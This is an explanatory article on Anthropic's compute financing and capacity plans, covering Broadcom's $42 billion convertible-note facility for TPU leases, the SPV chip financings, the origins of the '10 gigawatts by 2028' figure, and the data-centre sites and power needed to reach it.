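# Anthropic's 10-gigawatt compute plan and the Broadcom chip loan

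## Who is lending what to whom?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. It trains them, and runs them for customers, on very large numbers of specialised chips, many of which it leases. One of its lease commitments is $125.2 billion over five years for capacity on tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs and that Broadcom, a semiconductor company in Palo Alto, California, turns into finished products. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards the lease payments. Separately, investment firms and banks have committed $98 billion to companies that exist only to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. These deals are usually associated with a figure of 10 gigawatts of computing hardware by 2028.

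Economists call it vendor financing when a seller lends to its own customer, or guarantees that customer's debts, so that the customer can buy. Broadcom is doing both for Anthropic. The loan became public in a Reuters report of 1 October 2026, which the Utah broadcaster KSL carried as *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. In it, Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, said Broadcom was following its rival Nvidia, which had already used its own balance sheet to support chip sales. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, that Broadcom's double role as supplier and financier creates "potential conflicts of interest".

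### How a TPU reaches Anthropic

Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* describes how three companies divide the work of making a TPU. Google owns the software that runs on the chip and the architecture, which is the plan of what the chip computes and how. Broadcom turns that architecture into a layout that a factory can manufacture, and supplies the circuits that move data between chips at high speed, the power management and the packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates the silicon. Broadcom calls any AI chip that it makes to one customer's design an XPU, so a TPU is one kind of XPU. The financing announcements generally use the broader term.

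Broadcom does similar work for OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, under a separate 10-gigawatt programme that Broadcom and OpenAI announced in October 2025. Because Anthropic's plan is also for 10 gigawatts, headlines about Broadcom and "10 gigawatts" make the two easy to confuse.

Google, an investor in Anthropic, also sells it TPU capacity through its cloud business. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Google is not a named lender in any of the three arrangements in this section. Anthropic (2026) said in its April announcement of the Google and Broadcom agreement that it also uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's graphics processors, and named Amazon as its primary cloud provider and training partner.

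Broadcom can afford to lend $42 billion, though that is a large sum even for Broadcom. Broadcom (2026) reported free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, of $13.7 billion for the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026. At that rate, the full loan would equal about nine months of free cash flow.

### What a gigawatt of compute means

A gigawatt of compute is AI hardware that draws one billion watts of electricity, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Companies quote power rather than chip counts because chip speed changes so much between generations, and because a site can run only as much hardware as its electricity supply allows. The measure is loose because some sources count only the computing equipment, while others include cooling and the rest of a site's power. As a guide to cost, the deal Broadcom announced in June 2026 provided $35 billion for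 more than one gigawatt.

### The finance terms

A lease is a contract that lets someone use an asset for a fixed term in return for regular payments to its owner. The owner keeps the asset, and the user must pay the rent even if its business does worse than it hoped.

A convertible note is a debt that can be exchanged for shares of the borrower on set terms. Suppose a lender holds a $1,000 note that converts at $50 a share. The lender can take either repayment with interest or 20 shares, and will prefer the shares if they trade well above $50. The lender can therefore profit from a rise in the share price while still being owed repayment if the price doesn't rise.

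A special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company its backers set up for this one deal, borrows money to buy chips and leases them to Anthropic. The SPV owes the debt, so its lenders rely on Anthropic's rent for repayment and, if that falls short, on the chips.

A lien is a lender's legal claim on an asset that secures a debt. When the borrower sells the asset, first-lien lenders get their money before second-lien lenders receive anything, so second-lien lenders normally charge more.

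Residual value is what an asset will sell for at a later date, such as the end of a lease. It is hard to predict for AI chips, since a faster generation may lower the price of an older one. To address this risk, Broadcom provides residual value support, a promise to make up part of the shortfall if leased chips sell for less than the SPV owes on them. *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, 董's Chinese-language account of Bloomberg's reporting on the June deal, describes what happens if Anthropic misses its lease payments for a certain period. The SPV sells the chips to repay its lenders, and if the sale raises too little, Broadcom pays the full difference to the lenders whose debt it supports.

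As an example with invented numbers, suppose an SPV owes $70 to first-lien lenders and $20 to second-lien lenders when Anthropic stops paying rent. The SPV sells the chips for $50. All of that goes to the first-lien lenders, who are still owed $20. If Broadcom has promised to support the first-lien debt in full, it pays them the remaining $20. The second-lien lenders get nothing from the sale and have no such promise from Broadcom.

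### The $42 billion agreement

Broadcom has agreed to buy up to $42 billion of convertible notes from Anthropic. Anthropic later filed the contract as an exhibit to its prospectus, with some commercial terms blacked out. Rijo found in the filing that the contract took effect on 31 March 2026. The notes can only cover the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom under an equipment lease, so Anthropic can never draw the money as cash. When a fee falls due, Anthropic can issue a note instead of paying, which turns the fee into debt at 9% annual interest in normal conditions. The $42 billion maximum is about a third of the $125.2 billion lease commitment. KSL reported on 1 October 2026 that Broadcom may also designate a financing partner for the arrangement. Anthropic did not expect to sell any notes before it completed its share sale, so at the last reported date it had used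 none of the $42 billion.

Broadcom has agreed to wait for rent and, in the meantime, to accept notes that may one day become Anthropic shares. "Lend" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since Broadcom does not transfer $42 billion to Anthropic. The arrangement still has a real cost for Broadcom, which goes without cash that Anthropic would otherwise have had to pay.

### Three arrangements that reports often merge

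News coverage tends to confuse this agreement with two chip purchases that other lenders finance, because Broadcom and Anthropic take part in all three and each involves tens of billions of dollars. Headlines have added to the confusion. In August 2026, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reported talks with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, and a reader could easily have taken Broadcom for the borrower. The October deal, of about that size, put an SPV between Broadcom and the lenders. According to the headline of 董's article, Anthropic leases its TPUs from Google, but the article itself describes an SPV that buys the chips and leases them out.

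The table keeps the three apart, under the names that the following sections use for them.

| Arrangement | Date | Size | Lender | Borrower | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note facility | In effect from 31 March 2026; first reported 1 October 2026 | Up to $42 billion | Broadcom, or a financing partner that it designates | Anthropic | To cover lease fees that Anthropic owes Broadcom |
| June vehicle | Announced 9 June 2026 | $35 billion | Apollo-managed funds, Blackstone and global banks | An SPV that Apollo's Atlas SP Partners in effect owns | To buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic |
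| October vehicle | Announced 26 October 2026 | $63 billion | Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley (arranging the first lien); Blackstone (second lien) | A new SPV | To buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic |

Anthropic is the borrower only in the note facility. In the June and October vehicles, it owes rent to the owner of the chips, and the owner owes the lenders. Broadcom is a creditor under the note facility, but in the vehicles it sells the hardware and backs part of the debt. In their joint announcement of the October vehicle, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) say that Broadcom's residual value support equals the first-lien portion, but they don't give the size of that portion.

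The $98 billion in the two vehicles is for buying hardware, and most of it should end up with Broadcom as the seller. The $42 billion in notes buys no hardware and only postpones rent, so it would be a mistake to add the three sums to reach $140 billion. The press releases for the two vehicles do not mention the notes, so they don't show how much of the rent that the notes can cover is for the same chips.

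Broadcom (2026) presented the June vehicle as the first deal on a financing platform meant to support a combined total of more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 for several AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo (2026), whose funds led the $35 billion financing, likewise called the deal an initial investment.

### Timeline

- **4 September 2025:** Broadcom reported a $10 billion order for AI hardware from a customer that it did not name.
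- **October 2025:** Anthropic and Google announced an expansion of Anthropic's TPU capacity, with about one gigawatt due in 2026.
- **11 December 2025:** Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, identified the customer as Anthropic and disclosed a further $11 billion order.
- **12 February 2026:** Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $380 billion, according to the table of funding rounds in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.
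- **31 March 2026:** The note facility took effect, six months before the public heard of it.
- **6 April 2026:** Anthropic announced its agreement with Google and Broadcom for TPU capacity from 2027, and did not mention a loan.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic paid cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, in connection with the note facility.
- **May 2026:** Anthropic raised another $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion; the announcement, which its investor GIC also published, cited five gigawatts of TPU capacity with Google and Broadcom.
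- **1 June 2026:** Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.
- **9 June 2026:** Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone announced the June vehicle.
- **21 August 2026:** Dina reported that Broadcom was in talks to raise more than $60 billion of debt for chips for Anthropic and others.
- **1 October 2026:** Reuters revealed the note facility, working from a prospectus that Anthropic had not yet filed publicly.
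- **26 October 2026:** Anthropic (2026) filed the prospectus publicly, and the contract with Broadcom came out with it.
- **26 October 2026:** Three banks and Blackstone announced the October vehicle on the same day.
- **17 November 2026:** Anthropic proposed to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).
- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange.

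## What does the 10-gigawatt plan consist of?

Anthropic does not appear to have published a target of 10 gigawatts by 2028. In its April 2026 announcement, Anthropic promised only "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity, and the Reuters report on the loan, as published by KSL, used the same wording. The 10-gigawatt figure comes from other people, who have used it for different things. In June 2026 it meant data-centre space that Anthropic hoped to lease. On 2 September it meant chips that Broadcom expected to deliver during 2028. A press report of 18 September implies that Anthropic's total capacity from all suppliers will be about 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027.

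"10 gigawatts by 2028" most likely comes from the 2 September statement, because that was the first to combine the number and the year. But the statement referred to an addition in a single year. Under the same forecast, Broadcom would deliver a total of 16 gigawatts for Anthropic from 2026 to 2028.

### Where the figure comes from

The Information, a technology news site, reported on 11 June 2026 that Anthropic wanted to secure at least 10 gigawatts of data-centre capacity over the coming years by leasing buildings directly from developers. 董's *紧跟OpenAI！Anthropic拟签1吉瓦算力租约，中期目标剑指10吉瓦* relayed the report in Chinese. Anthropic had signed more than a dozen letters of intent, which together covered just over one gigawatt. The letters did not bind Anthropic, which had time to examine the developers and their sites and could still drop any of the projects. The report gave no year for reaching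 10 gigawatts, so it alone cannot explain the "by 2028" date.

Hock Tan of Broadcom gave 2028 as the year for the 10 gigawatts on 2 September, in the company's quarterly call with stock analysts. According to Statementdog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, Tan said Broadcom was deploying one gigawatt of Ironwood, the seventh version of the TPU, for Anthropic in 2026. He expected Anthropic to deploy another five gigawatts, of TPU version 8i, in 2027. For 2028, he said, Broadcom had "clear line of sight to deliver an incremental 10 gigawatts". Executives use "line of sight" for business they can foresee, whether or not a customer has signed for it.

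Tan confirmed to Blayne Curtis of Jefferies that the 10 gigawatts were for Anthropic alone. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein then added up the figures for all of Broadcom's customers and got roughly 20 gigawatts for 2028, with Anthropic and OpenAI accounting for about 15. Tan accepted the sum. He had put OpenAI at a little over five gigawatts for that year, so the sum works only if Anthropic adds 10 in 2028 itself. If the 10 gigawatts were a running total, Anthropic would add only four in 2028, less than in 2027.

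Rasgon's totals came to about 30 gigawatts over 2027 and 2028, half of it for Anthropic, but Tan would not promise that all of it would go into operation in that time. Customers need finished data centres before they can switch the chips on, and Broadcom had set its sales forecast somewhat lower to allow for this. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* gave the same yearly figures and caveat. Tan was speaking of fiscal years, and Broadcom's fiscal 2028 ends around early November 2028. The 16 gigawatts are therefore a forecast of what Broadcom could deliver by late 2028 if the data centres are ready.

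An incremental 10 gigawatts in 2028 could easily be misread as 10 gigawatts by 2028. Two days after the call, 22V Research (2026) described Anthropic as a customer with "5GW and 10GW of demand in 2027 and 2028, respectively". This is a fair summary, but without the word "incremental" a reader can take the second number for Anthropic's total by then. This explanation of the headline version is an inference, though it fits the number and the year better than the June report does.

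The phrase can also be read as a total, in which case it is roughly right. 华尔街见闻's *报道：Anthropic计划年底拥有约5吉瓦可用算力，明年再翻番*, citing the New York Times, reported on 18 September that Anthropic had told investors to expect about five gigawatts of usable capacity by the end of 2026. It expected roughly to double that by the end of 2027, to about 10 gigawatts. This is the closest thing to a 10-gigawatt plan from Anthropic itself, although the company gave the figures privately and they became public through the press. The figures cover chips from all suppliers, including Amazon and Broadcom.

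So the 10-gigawatt total is correct for the end of 2027, counting all suppliers. It is wrong for the end of 2028 and for the amount Broadcom expects to supply.

Broadcom's separate 10-gigawatt programme with OpenAI and its financing platform for more than 20 gigawatts may have helped spread the 10-gigawatt figure. Tan's figures for the platform imply about 16 gigawatts for Anthropic and a little over six for OpenAI, but anyone who assumed an equal split of the 20 would get 10 for each company.

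### Forecasts of Anthropic's total capacity

Measured AI, a newsletter about AI construction, has projected Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028 (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). The first three numbers are close to what Anthropic reportedly told investors. The table compares both sets of figures with Tan's forecast, which covers only chips from Broadcom.

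| Year | Broadcom chips added in the year (Tan) | Broadcom chips, running total from 2026 | Total capacity, as reportedly told to investors | Total capacity, Measured AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | – | About 1.5 GW | 1.4 GW |
| 2026 | 1 GW | 1 GW | About 5 GW | 5 GW |
| 2027 | 5 GW | 6 GW | About 10 GW | 9.5 GW |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 16 GW | – | Over 15 GW |

Tan's numbers are hard to reconcile with the other figures. Measured AI puts the growth in Anthropic's total capacity at 4.5 gigawatts in 2027, and the investor figures imply about five. Broadcom's five gigawatts would leave none of that growth for Amazon or AMD, which also have capacity to deliver. The gap widens in 2028, when Measured AI puts total growth at a little more than 5.5 gigawatts and Tan has Broadcom alone adding 10.

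The gap is probably partly because Tan was describing chips available for deployment, while Anthropic was describing capacity that it can use. A chip that leaves Broadcom in the autumn of 2027 may not run a model until 2028. Measured AI's last figure, "over 15", also has no upper limit. Even so, delay would have to affect a large part of Broadcom's deliveries to close the gap. Measured AI's path is the better guide to what Anthropic will be able to use at a given date, while Tan's forecast better reflects what Broadcom is preparing to sell.

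Estimates for later years are much higher. 22V Research used Anthropic's announced agreements to estimate that its capacity would grow from two gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade, though it cautioned that the timing could be imprecise. Adding up announcements also has more basic problems, which are apparent in the individual deals.

### The deals behind the capacity

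Google and Broadcom are the largest source of capacity. InterCapital puts the April 2026 agreement at approximately 3.5 gigawatts, supplied under an agreement that runs through 2031. Trendflows' *Anthropic's $30B Run-Rate and the 3.5 GW TPU Pact* counts this in addition to the gigawatt due from Google in 2026. The total is about 4.5 gigawatts, though Anthropic cited five in its May funding announcement.

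These amounts are less than a third of Tan's 16 gigawatts. The $125.2 billion lease commitment does not cover the rest either. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that the sum excludes interest, so it is reasonable to compare it with hardware costs. At the June vehicle's price of $35 billion for a little more than one gigawatt, $125.2 billion would pay for about 3.6 gigawatts or slightly more. This rough calculation suggests that the lease commitment is close in size to the April agreement and that most of the 2028 increment still lacks a lease of this kind.

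Anthropic does expect to buy more. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that the prospectus includes an estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity from 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic left out of its table of commitments. This capacity may be part of the 10 gigawatts that Tan foresees.

Amazon's agreement is similar in size to the one with Google and Broadcom. According to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to five gigawatts, and Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately, with an option for up to $20 billion more.

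Judging by leasing costs, $100 billion may fall far short of paying for five gigawatts over the decade. Parekh cites an estimate by Christian Okoye of the firm Occam Edge that chips for 245 megawatts of usable computing would cost Anthropic roughly $200 million a month at long-term cloud rates, or about $10 billion a year for each gigawatt. At this rate, five gigawatts would cost $50 billion a year, and $100 billion would last two years. Amazon's Trainium chips may be cheaper to rent, but they would have to cost about a fifth as much for $100 billion to cover five gigawatts for the decade. Anthropic can therefore meet its promise to Amazon while using much less than five gigawatts.

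SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also runs AI data centres, supplies far fewer gigawatts but is expensive. PitchBook (2026) describes a contract for Colossus, a SpaceX computing site, with more than 220,000 graphics processors and more than 300 megawatts. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which would total about $45 billion over three years. Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to paying only about $3.75 billion at any time. Anthropic later signed more deals with SpaceX, and Forlini puts the total for all the deals from May to October 2026 at up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

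AMD, which competes with Nvidia in graphics processors, will provide up to two gigawatts of its Instinct MI450 chips starting in 2027, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out*. AMD also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as the project reaches milestones. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of The Information's count of the deals, lists Microsoft as a supplier but does not give the size of its deal.

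The remaining capacity comes from smaller cloud firms and from data-centre developers, several of which began as bitcoin miners and already had large electricity connections. The evidence for these deals varies in quality. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traced some of them to company filings. For example, TeraWulf recorded its 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in a July filing, while CoreWeave announced its multi-year deal in a press release and did not describe it in any SEC filing. Other deals are only partnerships to find land and construct buildings. In August 2026, Macquarie, Anthropic and GIC announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will develop data centres and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements (Macquarie, 2026).

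In the ledger, a dash means that the source gives no figure.

| Supplier | Size | Dates | Price | How firm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Broadcom | About 1 GW, then about 3.5 GW more | 2026, then 2027 to 2031 | About $200 billion over five years to Google; $125.2 billion in TPU leases (the two may overlap) | Signed; Tan's larger totals are a forecast | InterCapital, Trendflows, 董, Forlini |
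| Amazon | Up to 5 GW | Ten years from April 2026 | More than $100 billion | Firm spending, with a ceiling on capacity | Axios |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | Listed among the signed deals | ServerNews |
| SpaceX | More than 300 MW at Colossus; – for later deals | Colossus to May 2029; the series through 2029 | $1.25 billion a month for Colossus; up to $120.5 billion for the series | Either side can leave the Colossus contract on 90 days' notice | PitchBook, Forlini |
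| AMD | Up to 2 GW | From 2027 | – | Signed, with a ceiling on capacity | Vested Finance |
| Fluidstack | – | – | $50 billion | Agreement reported | 华尔街见闻 |
| Nscale | – | Agreed August 2026 | $45 billion | Agreement reported, for a West Virginia project | 华尔街见闻, ServerNews |
| Riot Platforms | 191 MW | Agreed August 2026 | $9.1 billion | Agreement reported | ServerNews, Parekh |
| CoreWeave | – | Several years | $6.8 billion, as reported | Press release only | Cape Fear Advisors |
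| TeraWulf | About 401 MW | Delivery in 2027 and 2028, 20-year lease | – | Lease recorded in a company filing | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Hut 8, with Fluidstack as operator | 330 MW of site power | From the second quarter of 2027 | – | Project launched in October 2026 | Parekh |
| Theseus Infrastructure | – | Announced August 2026 | – | Partnership to develop sites | Macquarie |
| Stream Data Centers | Up to 1 GW | – | – | In talks as of October 2026 | Parekh |

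ServerNews also lists Akamai, Lambda and Volta Infra as suppliers. Parekh mentions a then-unannounced deal with IREN, another bitcoin miner.

### The Information's count

The Information added up the deals Anthropic signed in the 11 months from October 2025. They totaled 14.8 gigawatts and about $517 billion, according to a ServerNews report on 8 September 2026. An anonymous source told The Information that Anthropic had reserved another one to two gigawatts before that period. The Information acknowledged that there could be other, unreported deals.

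Google and Amazon together account for 11 of the 14.8 gigawatts. If Amazon's share is five, Google's is six, which matches the one gigawatt for 2026 plus the five that Anthropic cited in May. The Information therefore seems to have counted Amazon's share at its maximum. That leaves 3.8 gigawatts for everyone else, and AMD's maximum of two would be more than half of that. The 14.8 gigawatts seem to be the most that the signed deals could provide, and Anthropic probably has to pay for less.

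Six days earlier, Tan had forecast 16 gigawatts from Broadcom alone. The figures differ because Tan included business that Broadcom only expects, while The Information counted deals. If The Information's count includes about six gigawatts of TPUs, it leaves out the other 10 in Tan's forecast, which equal the entire 2028 increment. The 10 gigawatts in the "10 gigawatts by 2028" story therefore belong to the least firmly contracted part of Anthropic's expansion.

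The dollar totals have grown since September, and they measure different things. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* put the signed leasing deals at $530 billion in October. Forlini's total from the prospectus of 26 October is $542 billion to $567 billion, which combines $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 and 2027 with the $125 billion to $150 billion for later TPUs that Anthropic did not include in its table of commitments. About a week later, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported $895.4 billion of compute commitments from an amended prospectus.

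A rise of more than $300 billion in a week more likely reflects a wider definition than new deals. Global Data Center Hub notes that the October prospectus contained several overlapping measures of Anthropic's obligations. At the end of June, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Agreements after that date added about $245 billion. Anthropic left its overall total blank in the October version.

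The price per gigawatt varies between deals. The Riot deal comes to about $48 billion per gigawatt, and the Amazon deal to about $20 billion if Amazon delivers all five gigawatts. The contracts differ in length, in the chips they cover and in who pays for the building and the power.

### Rules for counting gigawatts

The same capacity can be counted twice, as with a campus under construction outside Baton Rouge, Louisiana. Hut 8, a former bitcoin miner, is developing the site, Fluidstack will lease and operate it, and Anthropic will supply the TPUs. Parekh reports that the campus will draw 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable computing. Adding the figure for Hut 8's site to the figure for the TPUs inside it would give 575 megawatts, more than twice what Anthropic can use there.

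The risk of double counting is growing because of how Anthropic now buys capacity. In an older cloud contract, the provider supplies the building, power and chips together, so one deal describes one block of capacity. Under an approach it calls Anthropic Direct, the company leases buildings and chips separately. Anthropic described its strategy in the prospectus as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). A building may therefore appear in one announcement and its chips in another, a year or more later. The June and October vehicles buy chips, while Theseus Infrastructure provides buildings, and those chips could end up in Theseus's buildings.

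The two 10-gigawatt figures may also overlap, so adding them to make 20 would be a mistake. 董 reported that Anthropic planned to use TPUs as the main hardware in the data centres it would lease directly. Much of the 10 gigawatts of buildings in the June report could therefore house the 10 gigawatts of chips in Tan's forecast.

Gigawatts of site power also need converting to be comparable with gigawatts of usable computing. The Louisiana campus needs about 1.35 megawatts of site power for each usable megawatt. At that ratio, a data centre with a 10-gigawatt supply would provide about 7.4 gigawatts of computing, and 10 gigawatts of computing would need a supply of about 13.5 gigawatts. Other sites will have different ratios. Tan did not specify which measure Broadcom uses. If the 16 gigawatts are the power that the chips themselves draw, their sites would need more than 21 gigawatts at the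 Louisiana ratio.

The agreements differ in how certain they are, though they are often treated as equal. A lease with minimum payments obliges Anthropic to pay even if it has no use for the chips. An "up to" figure sets only a maximum, and the Colossus contract can end within three months. Letters of intent don't oblige anyone to build or rent anything. A count of firm capacity should include leases with minimum payments at full size, "up to" deals only as far as a minimum payment supports them, and no letters of intent.

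Anthropic's reported 10 gigawatts are the total capacity it has in use at one moment, while Tan's 10 gigawatts are the capacity Broadcom expects to add over a year. Tan's figure can be added to an earlier total only if both cover the same suppliers and the new chips are running by the date in question.

In November 2026, Better Data Center Project, a group that studies the energy use of data centres, tried to match Anthropic's deals to individual sites. The group's *How AI is powered* (2026) found that only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of the roughly 15 under contract in October were tied to specific data centres.

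## Can the capacity be built and powered by 2028?

Anthropic will probably have about 10 gigawatts of usable computing from all suppliers by the end of 2028, even if construction runs up to a year late. It is much less likely to be running all 16 gigawatts of chips that Broadcom expects to deliver. Sites are publicly known for only a small part of that amount, and a new site can take more than two years from local approval to its first working chips.

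### What has to be ready first

A chip can't generate revenue until it is running in a finished building with electricity, cooling and network connections. The developer needs land and permits, then a grid connection or its own generators. Getting power often takes the longest. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that transformers, turbines, generators and substations can take years to procure (Hong, *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, 2026).

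Two projects by Hut 8, a former bitcoin miner, give an idea of how much time an existing grid connection saves. Hut 8 is building its River Bend campus in Louisiana from the ground up and expects to hand over the first data hall 16 to 18 months after announcing a tenant. On 1 December 2026, it announced a lease to an unnamed AI developer for a project using about 200 megawatts of grid capacity that was already connected and live. According to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out*, the company aims to complete this second project in the second quarter of 2027, four to seven months after the announcement.

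The building takes about a year to construct. River Bend's schedule allows 10 to 12 months from the first structural steel to the first hall. Cooling equipment is installed during that time, but a site may also need a new water supply. Dicki (2026) reported in May that Hut 8 would spend $16 million on a well, eight miles of water main and other improvements, and expected to finish them in late 2026. River Bend will recirculate its cooling water in a closed loop, so it will need less water.

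Power and cooling equipment is getting faster to install. Parekh cites Vertiv, a supplier that ships it in preassembled bundles and says this halves typical installation time.

Manufacturers can produce the chips while the building is under construction. An advanced chip typically takes several months to manufacture and package, and memory makers commonly sell the fast memory it uses about a year ahead. Buildings take longer and cost less than the chips inside them, so Anthropic's strategy is to secure the buildings first.

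### River Bend, Louisiana

River Bend, the 245-megawatt campus outside Baton Rouge, is the best-documented site for Broadcom-supplied TPUs. The project began before Anthropic became involved, and its schedule has changed.

Local officials approved it in January, apparently of 2025, and Hut 8 broke ground on the 611-acre site soon afterwards, according to the news site Mugglehead. Hut 8 then planned to complete one building by the end of that year and a second before the end of 2026. In November 2025 its chief executive, Asher Genoot, still expected operations to begin in late 2026 but had not confirmed a tenant, TodayOnChain reported. The local utility, Entergy, now gives the second quarter of 2027 as the start date, which is about half a year later than Genoot expected and further still behind the first plan.

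In December 2025, Fluidstack agreed to a 15-year, $7 billion lease at Hut 8's River Bend data centre in West Feliciana, with Google backing the payments (10/12 Industry Report, *Hut 8 lands a massive partnership for its West Feliciana data center*). The deal helped Hut 8 borrow $3.25 billion for construction. King & Spalding (2026), the law firm that advised Hut 8 on its building contract, calls River Bend the first single-sponsor data centre project to secure investment-grade construction bonds. The engineering company Jacobs is responsible for designing and building the data centre.

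Hut 8 told investors in August 2026 that workers had begun putting up structural steel in early June and the substation's steel in mid-July, and that it expected to finish the foundations by the end of August (Statement Dog, *Hut 8 Corp (HUT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*). On 5 October, WBRZ (2026), a Baton Rouge television station, toured the site with state and local officials and reported that Hut 8 was aiming for completion in 2027. The company held its groundbreaking ceremony that month, although the first steel had gone up four months earlier.

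S&P Global (2026) also gives the second quarter of 2027, but only for the first data hall. The rest may take until autumn. Mark Eidelman, Hut 8's head of investor relations, said on the August call that the bond investors had underwritten 16.5 years, which covered construction and the full 15-year lease. This leaves about 18 months to build. The financing closed by the end of April 2026, so the lenders seem to have allowed until about October 2027 to finish construction.

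The main reason for doubt, which Eidelman also raised, is that Hut 8 has never delivered a project of this size on such a timetable for customers like these. Genoot answered that the company ran all the work on one schedule with conservative assumptions. But Hut 8 is also building a 704-megawatt campus in Texas, where the first hall is due one quarter after River Bend's. It has now added the 200-megawatt project, the first it will fit out itself. Problems at either could take staff and attention away from River Bend.

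Local opposition looks like a smaller risk here than at many sites. The parish expects $90 million a year from the project, according to 10/12 Industry Report, and Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana* lists a tax rebate on data-centre equipment among the incentives Hut 8 expects to use. But Hut 8's political ties have drawn scrutiny. *Hut 8 donated to Gov. Landry's PAC months before Louisiana data center* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that a company tied to Hut 8 gave money to a political committee affiliated with Governor Jeff Landry about three months before the ceremony.

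Hut 8 and Anthropic have discussed much larger later phases. One would add up to 1,050 megawatts beyond River Bend, but Digitalisation World's *US AI infrastructure set for major expansion* says the companies will "explore" it, so it should not count towards 2028 capacity yet.

### Other sites

Much less information is available about other TPU sites. The June vehicle paid for TPUs drawing about one gigawatt, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* relays reports that they are going to data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) said it would invest $50 billion in data centres with Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York, with sites opening throughout 2026. The reported Texas and New York sites are probably part of this project, though Anthropic did not say which chips it would use there. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, said in September that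 the one gigawatt of TPUs was already being deployed.

Anthropic has leased other large sites without saying publicly whether they will hold TPUs. The TeraWulf lease is for a site in Hawesville, Kentucky, and is worth $19 billion, according to ServerNews' Russian report *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026). The Nscale agreement in West Virginia covers 460 megawatts for six years, according to Kobie (2026) in *Reports*. Nscale may supply chips from another maker, since a cloud provider usually brings its own hardware. The first stage of the Nova Scotia site is 95 megawatts, according to Riehl (2026) in *Anthropic signs lease for $10-billion Nova Scotia data centre*.

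| Site | Developer or provider | Computing capacity | First capacity due | Broadcom TPUs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River Bend, Louisiana | Hut 8, with Fluidstack | 245 MW | Second quarter of 2027 | Yes |
| Texas and New York | Fluidstack | – | During 2026 | Reported for both states |
| Indiana | – | – | – | Reported for the state |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | TeraWulf | 401 MW | Second half of 2027 | Not stated |
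| Monarch campus, West Virginia | Nscale | 460 MW | – | Not stated |
| Nova Scotia | EverWind | 95 MW at first | Late 2027 | Not stated |

Theseus Infrastructure named no sites when it launched in August 2026. Macquarie said at the time that the partners would "identify and develop new sites", mainly in the United States at first.

### The gas generators

Anthropic has also started to buy power equipment itself. It agreed to pay $3.4 billion for gas-fired generators with a total capacity of 1.7 gigawatts. Anthropic signed the deal in late September 2026. The Financial Times revealed it on 8 November, and news coverage often dates the purchase to that month. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* that the newspaper relied on one person who knew about the deal. The price has some independent support, as Hong notes that in September the investment bank Piper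 Sandler described a $3.4 billion sale by the same seller to an unnamed "frontier AI lab".

The seller was OnePWR Solutions of San Antonio, Texas, which had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier and then needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic had first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR but instead took over the orders, along with the engineering and construction work needed to install the generators.

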